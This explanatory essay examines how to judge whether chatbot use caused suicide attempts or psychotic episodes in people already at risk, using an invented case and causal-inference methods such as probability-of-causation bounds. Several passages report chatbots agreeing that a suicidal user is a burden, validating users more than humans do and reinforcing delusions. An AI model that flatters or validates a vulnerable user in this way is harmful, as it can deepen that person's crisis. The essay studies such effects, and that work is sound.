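# Attributing Individual Harm to an AI System When the Person Was Already at Risk

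## Why harm to people already at risk is hard to attribute

Attributing harm to an AI system means working out whether the system caused an injury, illness or death, or whether the event would have happened anyway. The problem has become pressing for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some people who used them heavily later suffered a suicidal crisis, a psychotic episode (a loss of contact with reality) or another serious harm. Clinicians have published such cases, and families have sued over some of them. Many of the users were already at risk, meaning that illness, an earlier suicide attempt, isolation or something similar had raised their chance of the harm before the AI use in question. Doctors have long had the same difficulty with drugs. Most people who take a drug are already ill, so when they get worse, the illness is as plausible a cause as the drug.

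An invented case, which later sections reuse, shows how attribution becomes difficult. Dana is 24 and has had depression since she was 19. She attempted suicide at 21 and recovered. One spring she loses her job, and over the next six weeks her use of a chatbot climbs from about 20 minutes a day to about three hours, most of it late at night. She sleeps less and stops answering her friends. Some of the chatbot's replies urge her to call a crisis line, but others agree with her that she is a burden to her family. At the end of the sixth week she attempts suicide again and survives.

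Four accounts fit these facts:

1. The system caused the crisis. Dana would have got through the spring without an attempt had she not spent those hours with the chatbot.
2. The system worsened a crisis already under way. Dana was declining after she lost her job, and the conversations made an attempt likelier, or brought it forward.
3. The worsening drove the use. Dana turned to the chatbot because she could not sleep and had nobody else to talk to at night, and the attempt would have come in the same week without it.
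4. The system delayed the crisis. The conversations carried Dana through several bad nights, and without them she would have attempted suicide sooner.

A chart of Dana's minutes per day looks the same in all four cases. Her chat log is of limited help, because a reply agreeing that she is a burden may have hurt her badly or made no difference to what she did.

### Baseline, counterfactual and comparison

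The accounts disagree about Dana's underlying trajectory, which is how her condition would have changed without the exposure. The exposure is the AI use or AI behaviour whose effect is in question, and it has to be compared with a specific alternative. One can compare Dana's three hours a day with 20 minutes a day, with no chatbot at all, or with three hours on a chatbot that never agreed she was a burden. These comparisons may give different answers, because the chatbot's companionship could have helped her while particular replies harmed her.

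The counterfactual is what would have happened to Dana under the chosen alternative. Nobody can observe it, because she lived through that spring only once. Investigators have to compare her with similar people or with herself at other times, and most of the argument in this field is about whether those comparisons are good enough.

Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 people with Dana's history who use a chatbot lightly and 1,000 who use it heavily. Over six weeks, 18 of the light users and 34 of the heavy users attempt suicide. The researcher takes the light users' 1.8 percent as the baseline risk, the chance of the harm over a stated period without the exposure. The relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, here 34/18, or about 1.9, so heavy use seems to have nearly doubled the risk of a suicide attempt.

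In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chatbot has no effect on anyone. The six-week risk is 5 percent for people who have just lost a job or a partner and 1 percent for everyone else, whatever they do online. But a recent loss also keeps people awake and on their phones, so heavy users are more likely to have had one.

| Group | Recent loss (5% risk) | No recent loss (1% risk) | Attempts per 1,000 |
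|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 600 people, 30 attempts | 400 people, 4 attempts | 34 |
| Light users | 200 people, 10 attempts | 800 people, 8 attempts | 18 |

This is confounding, which occurs when another factor influences both the exposure and the harm. The heavy users' true baseline risk was 3.4 percent, and the light users were a poor comparison group. A researcher who knows about the losses can correct for them by comparing people with a recent loss only with each other. Among these people, heavy and light users have the same 5 percent risk, so the relative risk falls to 1.

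Reverse causation, in which the worsening condition drives the AI use, is harder to remove. Employers' records can show when someone lost a job, but hardly anything records the night Dana's hopelessness deepened. If her use rose with it hour by hour, a fair comparison would need someone who was equally hopeless that night but did not use the chatbot. Reverse causation can also make heavy use look protective when it is not, if people in the deepest crises withdraw from everything, including their phones.

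Even a relative risk free of these errors describes a group. If the chatbot had caused the number of attempts to rise from 18 to 34, about 18 of the 34 would have happened without it, and the relative risk would not show which ones.

### Why counting cases settles nothing

Public discussion often starts from a count of known cases. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal put the number of suicides publicly linked to chatbots since March 2023 at 11, and warned that a link does not establish causation. Interpreting such a count requires an estimate of how many users would die by suicide if chatbots had no effect.

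A rough answer takes two inputs. OpenAI gave the first in February 2026, when OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week. The second is the world suicide rate, about 9 per 100,000 people a year:

900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year, or about 1,560 a week.

So even if a chatbot had no effect on anyone, about 1,560 of its users would still die by suicide every week. Many of them would have talked to it recently, and some of those conversations would be about suicide. Attempts like Dana's are far more common. WHO, the United Nations health agency, cites indications that there are more than 20 attempts for each adult suicide, which would mean over 31,000 attempts a week among the same users.

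Both inputs are reasonable as round numbers. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives WHO's estimate for 2021 as 727,000 deaths, with an age-standardised rate (adjusted to a standard mix of ages) of 8.9 per 100,000. Dividing the deaths by a world population of about 7.9 billion gives an unadjusted rate of 9.2. The user figure has since grown to 1.2 billion a week, which OpenAI announced in September 2026 and which would raise the expected deaths to 108,000 a year. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study of ChatGPT use, by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, saying that the count is based on logins and browser cookies. One person with two accounts may therefore be counted twice.

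The calculation treats ChatGPT's users as a random sample of humanity, which they are not. Suicide rates in 2021 ranged from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to UN News (2025). Applied to all 900 million users, those rates would give 36,000 and 103,500 deaths a year, so the mix of countries alone could change the estimate a lot. *Suicide and self-harm*, from the health statistics institute IHME, puts the average age at death by suicide at 47 and shows more than twice as many deaths among men as among women. A user base younger or more female than the world's adults would therefore probably have a lower expected rate. Excluding small children would push the expected rate up, because the world rate includes them but they almost never die by suicide and rarely have chatbot accounts. The calculation also assumes that the same 900 million people use the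 system all year, although some leave and others join, and that people in distress are no more likely than others to use it. If they are more likely to, the expected number of deaths is higher even if the system causes none of them.

The small number of known cases, eleven compared with 81,000, does not show that chatbots are safe. A death becomes publicly linked to a chatbot only if someone finds the conversations and tells a reporter or a court, and nobody knows what share of relevant deaths meets both conditions.

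Tracking the total number of suicides would not help much either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1 percent (a relative risk of 1.01), about 810 more people would die each year, and a 1 percent reduction would prevent about as many deaths. Either effect would matter a great deal but would be too small to detect in the total. WHO's estimate of suicides worldwide rose from 703,000 in 2019 to 727,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A 30 percent rise in risk among all 900 million users would produce about the same increase of 24,000.

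Psychotherapy offers a parallel. Freedenthal cites research in which roughly 10 percent of people who died by suicide in the United States had seen a mental health professional within the previous week. People in danger seek help, so few would conclude from this that the appointments caused the deaths. A particular therapist may still have done harm, but showing it would require evidence beyond the timing.

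### What OpenAI's prevalence figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated from the company's own traffic that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had an estimated 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is about 1.2 million people a week.

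The 0.15 percent figure shows how many people in apparent danger are using ChatGPT, and any service that reaches a tenth of humanity will have many such users. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, note that 12.8 million adults in the United States seriously considered suicide in 2023, about one adult in twenty. To measure ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would have to compare these users with similar people who did not use it, or with the same people at other times, and the 0.15 percent figure involves no such comparison.

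Changes in the figure would be just as hard to interpret. If people came to find a chatbot easier to confide in than a doctor, the share would rise with no increase in suicidal crises. It could also rise if ChatGPT kept at-risk people alive, because they might still be using it in distress the following week.

OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. When real cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can account for much of the total. In a hypothetical example, 0.10 percent of users express suicidal intent, and the system catches 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else. It then reports a rate of 0.15 percent, and nearly half of the people it flagged are false alarms. The system can also miss people who hide their intentions, which lowers the reported rate.

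In the same publication, OpenAI estimated that its updated model cut replies that fell short of the company's own standards on suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. This estimate describes a change in the replies users were exposed to. OpenAI reported no data on whether fewer users came to harm as a result.

Two later updates give no new prevalence rate. The February 2026 update gives only the total number of users, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, calls acute cases "uncommon" without giving a number. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers' use (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). OpenAI had warned in 2025 that improvements in its methods might make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones, so a newer rate alone would not show a trend. The company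 holds the records that could support a real comparison. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the companies' secrecy for much of the current ignorance.

### Reports that a chatbot prevented an attempt

Reports from other users give some support to the idea that the chatbot held off Dana's crisis. Freedenthal collects several, including one from a woman who told the *Boston Globe* that ChatGPT had several times stopped her from killing herself. Freedenthal also cites a study in which 3 percent of participants said that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers had not asked about suicide, so no leading question prompted these answers.

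These self-reports are weak evidence of benefit. Each person is making a claim about what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe, and the crisis might have passed that night anyway. Surveys also miss anyone who turned to a chatbot and then died. Freedenthal believes the people she has spoken to, but she calls the reports anecdotes and notes that one viral story about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack was a hoax.

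Collecting accounts more carefully does not solve the problem. Ajmani and colleagues gathered written testimony from 53 adults in the United States who had used an AI system during a mental health crisis. They recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation, and asked each respondent to describe the most memorable occasion. This was a sensible way to learn why people turn to chatbots, which was the study's aim. It cannot show how often chatbots help, because the sample includes nobody who went through a crisis without AI, and a memorable occasion is unlikely to be typical.

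Accounts of harm, like accounts of rescue, come from people who chose to share them. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals involving chatbots, and Mills Rodrigo notes the selection bias of relying on submissions. People who felt no effect either way have little reason to write in. A reader who discounts accounts of rescue for this reason has to discount accounts of harm equally when judging how common either outcome is.

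Both kinds of story may be true. A chatbot that prevented 500 suicides a year and caused 500 others would leave the expected total of 81,000 unchanged. So neither the base rate nor a list of deaths is enough to determine whether the system harmed Dana. Even if its average effect were zero, it could still have contributed to her second attempt while helping to prevent someone else's.

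## What it means for an AI system to cause or contribute to a harm

Saying that a chatbot contributed to Dana's second attempt can mean at least five things. Each meaning compares what happened with what would have happened under some alternative to the exposure.

1. The system was a but-for cause: without the exposure, the harm would not have happened as and when it did.
2. It brought the harm forward: the harm was coming anyway, but later.
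3. It made the harm worse: the harm was coming anyway, but in a milder form.
4. It was one sufficient cause among several: the exposure was enough to produce the harm, and so was something else.
5. It failed to prevent the harm: the harm would have happened without the system too, but a better response from the system would have averted it.

The claims overlap because a system that made an attempt happen sooner was also a but-for cause of that attempt, which would not otherwise have happened when it did. Showing that the attempt depended on the system therefore does not show whether a later or milder one would have happened without it.

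### The five claims tested on Dana's case

The but-for claim is true if Dana would not have attempted suicide that last night without her conversations with the chatbot. In one variant, invented like all the others here, a former partner sends her cruel messages the same evening. She reads them, and either the messages or the conversations would have been enough on their own to bring on the attempt. If either had been absent, she would still have attempted suicide that night because of the other, so neither is a but-for cause.

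The chatbot hastened Dana's suicide attempt if she would otherwise have made it three weeks later, when her savings ran out. But if a job offer would have arrived in the second week and her depression would have lifted, the chatbot caused an attempt that she would otherwise never have made. Because a suicidal crisis can pass, the claim that "it would have happened eventually" is a prediction about what she would have done without the chatbot, which nobody could observe.

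An AI system can worsen a harm only if the harm comes in degrees, as Dana's depression and injuries do. If she had died, the system could have deepened her depression beforehand or caused her to die sooner, but it could not have made the death itself more severe.

If losing her job would have been enough, given Dana's history, without the conversations, then the conversations were one sufficient cause among several. The same was true on the evening she read the former partner's messages, which would also have been enough. If she had left the messages unread until morning, they would still have been enough to cause an attempt, but they would have played no part in the one that happened. Philosophers call it overdetermination when two sufficient causes both operate, and pre-emption when one acts before the other can.

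One could plausibly claim that the chatbot failed to prevent Dana's attempt, because she told it how she felt and might have called someone if its replies had pressed her harder. The claim would be much weaker if she had used it only to write job applications. A more inquisitive system might still have asked how she was, but other people, such as her landlord, might have asked too. Nearly everyone who met Dana that spring failed to prevent the attempt in this sense, so the claim means little without a standard for what the system should have done.

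### One transcript, four alternatives

All five claims require specifying an alternative to what the system did, and the choice of alternative can reverse the verdict. Suppose that at 1 a.m. on the last night, Dana writes that her family would be better off without her. The system agrees that she has been a burden, gives her the number of a crisis line and invites her to keep talking. She talks for two hours and attempts suicide at 3 a.m. The table stipulates what she would have done under four alternatives, although no real investigator could know this.

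| Alternative that night | What Dana would have done | Verdict on the actual system |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Lain awake alone and attempted suicide at 1 a.m. | It delayed the attempt by two hours |
| A safer model that never agrees she is a burden | Talked until she fell asleep, with no attempt | It was a but-for cause |
| A search engine | Read pages that matched her mood and attempted suicide at 3 a.m. | It made no difference |
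| A human confidant | Let a friend come over, with no attempt | It was a but-for cause |

The first two rows together describe a failure to prevent the attempt, which happens without AI but not with a better system. A lawyer might compare the chatbot with a safer model, while a company compares it with no AI at all. They could then agree on every fact about Dana and still disagree about whether the chatbot caused the attempt.

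Some evidence helps show which alternatives are realistic. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that people in a first psychotic episode often consult search engines about their delusional perceptions, so a person without a chatbot may ask the same question elsewhere. The review also describes tests with simulated users in which some chatbots reinforced delusions less than others, which suggests that a safer model is a realistic alternative.

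Human confidants probably differ from chatbots too. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which popular models validated users 50 percent more than humans did. That average cannot show what Dana's friend would have said at 1 a.m. She had also stopped answering her friends by then, so comparing the system with a friend means measuring it against help she no longer had. But the comparison needs a starting date too. If six weeks of chatbot use were the reason she had stopped answering, a fair comparison would start six weeks earlier, when she was still in touch with her friends.

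### Why the but-for test fails, and a repair

If two causes were each sufficient for Dana's attempt (overdetermination), neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the attempt would have happened if either one had been absent. The test also seems to fail under pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have led to the same outcome. If, without the chatbot, Dana would have read the messages at 9 a.m. and attempted suicide then, an attempt that day did not depend on the chatbot.

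Describing the harm more precisely helps with pre-emption. The attempt at 3 a.m. did depend on the chatbot, which is why the definition of a but-for cause includes the words "as and when it did". But the more precise description does not help if both causes act at the same hour. It also counts too many events as causes, because a neighbour's phone call that delayed Dana by ten minutes would be a but-for cause of the attempt at 3 a.m.

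The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more general repair. Their subject is actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event, as opposed to general statements such as "smoking causes cancer". Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified their definition to three conditions:

- The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
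- There are other facts (possibly none) such that, if those facts stay as they actually were, changing the suspected cause removes the harm.
- No smaller part of the suspected cause would meet these conditions by itself.

In Halpern's example of pre-emption, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw is still a cause, because if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives when she does not throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it changes nothing, whichever facts we hold fixed.

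Dana's unread messages work the same way. Let C stand for the conversations, M for the messages, N for an attempt in the night, R for an attempt in the morning and O for an attempt by noon. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

N = C  
R = 1 if M = 1 and N = 0  
O = 1 if N = 1 or R = 1

The actual values were 1 for C, M, N and O, and 0 for R. Setting C to 0 makes N = 0, which makes R = 1, so O is still 1 and C fails the but-for test. Setting C to 0 while holding R at its actual value of 0 gives O = 0, so the conversations are a cause of the attempt. The unread messages are not a cause.

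If Dana reads the messages that night, either the conversations (C = 1) or the messages (M = 1) are enough to lead to the attempt (O = 1). Only changing both C and M would prevent it, whichever other facts are held fixed. On Halpern's definition, the pair is therefore the cause, and the conversations are "part of a cause". If the attempt had required both, each would have been a but-for cause. The definition thus distinguishes two situations that the word "contributed" would describe in the same way.

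One drawback of this definition is that its verdict depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the harm came about can turn part of a cause into a full cause. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already concluded that equations alone do not capture people's causal judgements, and added assumptions about what normally happens. The definition also presupposes the facts that are hardest to establish in Dana's case, because someone must already know that the messages would have been enough.

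### When causing becomes harming

The two leading formal accounts of harm add a judgement about how well off the person should have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the actual outcome with the outcome under a chosen default action. If U measures how good an outcome is for the person, then

harm = the average of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)),

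taken over what might have happened under the default, given everything known about the case. When U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the harm to someone who died is the chance that they would have lived under the default. With no exposure as the default, this is the probability of causation, which the next section calculates.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the account with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so 80 percent survive again. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived untreated:

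Treatment 1: benefit 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, harm 0, net 0.3  
Treatment 2: benefit 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, harm 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, net 0.3

Two chatbots could differ in the same way while the same number of their users attempted suicide.

The obvious weakness is that the result depends on which default action is used for comparison, and *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens and colleagues, leaves that choice to the person asking. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies the idea to software that advises human experts. It takes the unaided expert as the default, so the software can do harm only where the expert would have been right alone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that an action never counts as harmful if it is itself the default. A doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction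 has surely harmed the patient, but the calculated harm is zero if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that the doctor's action is harmless only compared with itself, and that "no treatment" is the right comparison for this question. The reply is sound, but a company could still abuse the choice by naming its own standard model as the default, which would make that model's calculated harm zero.

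Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and is an actual cause, in roughly Halpern's sense, of their getting this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if the alternative would not have turned out even worse. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is slightly hurt. If the only other option was to do nothing, which would have hurt Bob more badly, the car harmed him but not strictly. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he could then have steered clear, the harm is strict.

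Their default also provides the missing standard for judging a failure to prevent harm. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Similarly, whether a chatbot's silence harmed Dana depends on what its users are entitled to expect in a crisis.

Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a drowning soldier. An officer decides not to attempt a rescue, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer gone in, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The account of Beckers and colleagues allows one to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire. With that fact fixed, the soldier survives the rescue, so the officer's decision caused the death and counts as a harm, although the soldier would have died either way. Similarly, a chatbot would be blamed under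 this account for withholding help that could not have worked. The objection is strong when the charge is failure to prevent harm, and the plain counterfactual comparison seems the better test in such cases.

### What the four types of "AI psychosis" claim

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous divide psychotic episodes involving chatbots into four types according to the system's role, and the types imply different causal claims. Torous explains them in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

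A chatbot is a catalyst when it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it. This is a but-for claim that compares what happened with what would have happened without a chatbot. Torous adds a stricter condition, that the person was not likely to develop the illness. Someone weeks away from a first episode of schizophrenia also has no history of psychosis, but a chatbot might only bring that episode forward. Torous thinks true catalyst cases are very rare and hard to prove.

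An amplifier worsens an illness that the person already has. Torous's example is a patient who is managing well until a romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people. The claim may be that the system made the illness worse, or that it made a relapse happen sooner. The typology covers psychosis and Dana has depression, but "amplifier" is the closest match to the account in which the chatbot worsened a crisis already under way.

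A chatbot acts as a coauthor when it helps build a story that moves the person towards risky action. In 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his statement that he was an assassin. The causal claim in this case is about the break-in. The chatbot could be a but-for cause, meaning that the break-in would not have happened without it, even if it caused no illness. It could also be one of several influences that were each enough to lead to the break-in.

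When the chatbot is the object of a delusion, the person may believe that it is conscious or has supernatural powers. Classifying a case this way does not by itself imply any of the five claims. Torous says that a person who is developing schizophrenia and fixates on a chatbot would probably still develop the illness even if the chatbot were taken away.

None of the four types covers an AI system's failure to prevent harm. A case can also fit more than one type, for example when a chatbot is the object of a patient's delusion and also worsens it. Assigning a type therefore cannot replace stating what would have happened otherwise.

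### The sceptical reply

Sceptics can extend the point about objects to chatbot-related delusions as a whole. People had delusions about radio, television and satellites long before chatbots, and few would say that television makes people psychotic. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people use current technology to explain experiences they do not understand. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who thought their smartphones were reading their thoughts. On this view, a chatbot's presence in a delusion reflects the technology of the time and is not evidence that the chatbot caused the illness.

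This is a good argument against inferring a cause from the content of a delusion. It is weaker against claims about timing and severity, because a chatbot replies and may agree with the delusion. Torous notes that a clinician can point out that television, by contrast, is a one-way medium. Augustin and colleagues propose that delusions about technology may be giving way to delusions that people build through conversation with it. They call this a working hypothesis and leave open whether the mechanism is new or an intensified form of an old one.

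A person's predisposition does not settle whether an AI system contributed to the harm. The researcher Chancellor told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that AI can "spark the downward spiral" but does not create the biological conditions for delusions. If an episode would not have happened without both the predisposition and the conversations with the AI, each was a but-for cause of it.

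### The feedback-loop account

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how vulnerability and chatbot behaviour might combine. The title borrows the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. In their account, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot tends to agree, partly because its training rewarded replies that human raters liked. The user gives the agreement extra weight because it fits what they already believe, and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot then generates its next reply from text that includes this firmer statement, and the cycle repeats. People with psychosis may be at greater risk because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolated people may also be at greater risk because they have fewer people to contradict them.

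The researchers tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch. Another copy played the chatbot, in one of six styles from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive, and a third rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Higher paranoia in a chatbot message predicted higher paranoia in the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia also predicted the chatbot's (0.450).

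These results show that the loop can occur in text, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they cannot show that it occurs in people, because no person took part. The instructions also partly produced the result, since they told the chatbot in some runs to reinforce paranoia. The coefficients do not estimate anyone's risk.

A feedback loop also complicates reverse causation. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then worsens the condition. If Dana's hopelessness on Monday drove her use that night, and the replies deepened her hopelessness on Tuesday, then causation ran in both directions. Halpern's definition applies only to models without feedback, but an investigator can remove the loop from the model by giving each night its own variables. The investigator can then ask whether a particular night's replies, compared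 with a named alternative, changed what followed.

### Why shares of causation need not add up to 100 percent

When factors interact, there is no arithmetical basis for dividing their joint effect and saying that the chatbot was, for instance, 30 percent responsible. Suppose that the following invented figures give the six-week risk of an attempt in people with Dana's history, and that they describe true causal effects.

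| | No replies agreeing she is a burden | Replies agreeing she is a burden |
|---|---|---|
| No job loss | 1% | 2% |
| Job loss | 2% | 10% |

Suppose 1,000 people have lost their jobs and received replies from an AI system, and 100 of them attempt suicide. Without the replies there would have been 20 attempts, so the replies account for 80 percent of them. Without the job losses there would also have been 20, so the job losses account for 80 percent too. Both figures are correct even though they add up to 160 percent, because many of the attempts needed both factors, and removing either would have prevented them.

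Of the 100 attempts, 10 would happen with neither factor, 10 more from job loss alone, 10 more from the replies alone, and 70 only when the two combine. The data provide no basis for assigning the 70 to one factor or the other. Splitting them equally attributes 45 percent of the attempts to the replies, and assigning them all to the replies attributes 80 percent. Either choice is a convention about responsibility, which a court may have reasons to adopt.

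The shares of attempts attributable to each of two factors can add up to 200 percent if every attempt needs both factors. The total can fall to zero if either factor would have been enough by itself (overdetermination), because removing only one then prevents no attempts.

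## From group risk to the probability that one person's harm was caused

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 2,000 people with histories like Dana's to two groups of 1,000, one with access to a chatbot for a year and one without. During the year, 30 people in the chatbot group and 20 in the other group attempt suicide. The yearly risk is 3 percent with the chatbot and 2 percent without it, so the relative risk (RR) is 1.5. These figures and all later variations on them are invented.

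One of the 30 asks whether the chatbot caused her attempt. The usual answer starts from the 20 attempts that would have happened anyway, which leaves 10 extra ones. If nothing else distinguishes her from the other 29, her chance of being one of the 10 is one third. In general, where R1 is the risk with the exposure and R0 the risk without it,

probability of causation = (R1 − R0) / R1 = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3.

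The probability of causation exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2. This is the basis of the doubling rule, which some courts use to decide whether an exposure "more likely than not" caused an injury. Under that rule, all 30 people would lose their cases, although the chatbot added ten attempts.

Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, described the unqualified use of this fraction as one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make. The missing qualifications are assumptions. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, proved that the formula is exact if two of them hold:

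- There is no confounding.
- The exposure never protects anyone. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, or "no prevention".

### If the chatbot protects some people

Randomization deals with confounding within the trial but doesn't support the second assumption. Each participant belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would do with and without the chatbot. The last two columns of the table show two very different ways to produce the trial's result.

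| Type of person | Attempt with chatbot | Attempt without | Number if nobody is protected | Number if as many as possible are protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Yes | No | 10 | 30 |
| Protected | No | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| Attempts either way | Yes | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| No attempt either way | No | No | 970 | 950 |

Both columns give 30 attempts with the chatbot and 20 without it. In one, the chatbot caused 10 of the 30 attempts; in the other it caused all 30 and prevented 20 more. Because nobody can live through the year both ways, even an enormous trial could not tell the columns apart. The trial therefore shows only that the probability of causation (PC) lies within a range:

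max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − R0)/R1).

The lower bound is one third, and the upper bound is 1 because 0.98/0.03 is above 1. Tian and Pearl credit these bounds to a 1989 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, and show that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg point out in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) that the upper bound drops below 1 only if the two risks add up to more than 100 percent. Yearly risks of attempting suicide almost never add up to that much, so a trial alone will rarely rule out that the chatbot caused every attempt among its users.

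The accounts of rescue that Freedenthal collected make it hard to assume that nobody benefits from chatbots, though that assumption may be reasonable for some poisons. Even a little protection changes the probability of causation. If the chatbot protected 5 people in 1,000, it must have harmed 15 to produce the trial's result, so the probability is 15/30, or one half.

The doubling rule therefore holds in only one direction. Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 means that the probability of causation is above one half, but the probability can also be above one half when the relative risk is below 2. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that when the relative risk is below 2, the epidemiology alone cannot show whether causation is more likely than not.

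Recent theory has extended the bounds to more cases, but a gap remains between the lower and upper bounds. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved a single formula for exposures and outcomes with any number of levels, which would suit a dose such as hours of use per day. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range. That knowledge has to come from a source other than the trial's totals.

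### If people choose the exposure themselves

Dana chose how much to use the chatbot rather than being assigned an amount in a trial, so her rising use is itself a clue to how she was doing. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) makes the same point about Ann, who takes aspirin for a headache. Her decision to take it is evidence that the headache is bad, so trial participants who took aspirin because a researcher told them to are not a fair guide to what would have happened to her.

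Tian and Pearl's solution combines a trial with data on people who chose for themselves. Suppose that half of all people like Dana use the chatbot, and that 40 of 1,000 users and 10 of 1,000 non-users attempt suicide. The relative risk is 4, and the simple formula gives 75 percent. But suppose the trial shows that 2 percent of such people would attempt suicide without the chatbot, which is 40 of these 2,000. Non-users account for 10 of those 40, so 30 users would have attempted suicide without the chatbot. That is 10 fewer than the 40 users who did, so the lower bound is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. The upper bound is still 100 percent.

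Self-selection can also raise the figure. In the conference version of *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, the drug raises deaths from 14 to 16 per 1,000, so the simple formula gives 12.5 percent. Among people who decide for themselves whether to take it, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would die if nobody took the drug, and the non-users account for all 28. Neither of the two users who died would therefore have died without the drug, so the probability of causation is 100 percent. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, and the method needs trial and observational data that describe the same population. Still, the example shows that even a good trial can give a very wrong figure for people who chose the exposure.

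### Attempts that were only brought forward

The calculations so far depend on whether an attempt happened within the year, not on when it happened. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) shows how much timing can matter. It separates excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played any part, including by making the harm happen sooner. The formula gives the share of cases that are excess, but courts and doctors usually use "probability of causation" to mean the share that are etiologic.

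Greenland and Robins give the example of former soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have without the radiation. If the radiation added six cases and did not affect the other 18, it caused a quarter of the 24. If it made every case appear five years sooner, it contributed to all of them. The data are the same either way, and they note that studying more people would not settle the question.

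The chatbot trial has the same weakness. Suppose that without the chatbot, attempts occur at a steady rate of 20 a year, and that the chatbot makes each one happen a third sooner. An attempt due in month 9 happens in month 6, and one due in month 18 happens in month 12. All 30 attempts due over 18 months therefore happen within the first year. Only the 10 that were due after month 12 are excess cases, so the formula still gives one third. Yet the chatbot was a but-for cause of all 30, because it hastened each one.

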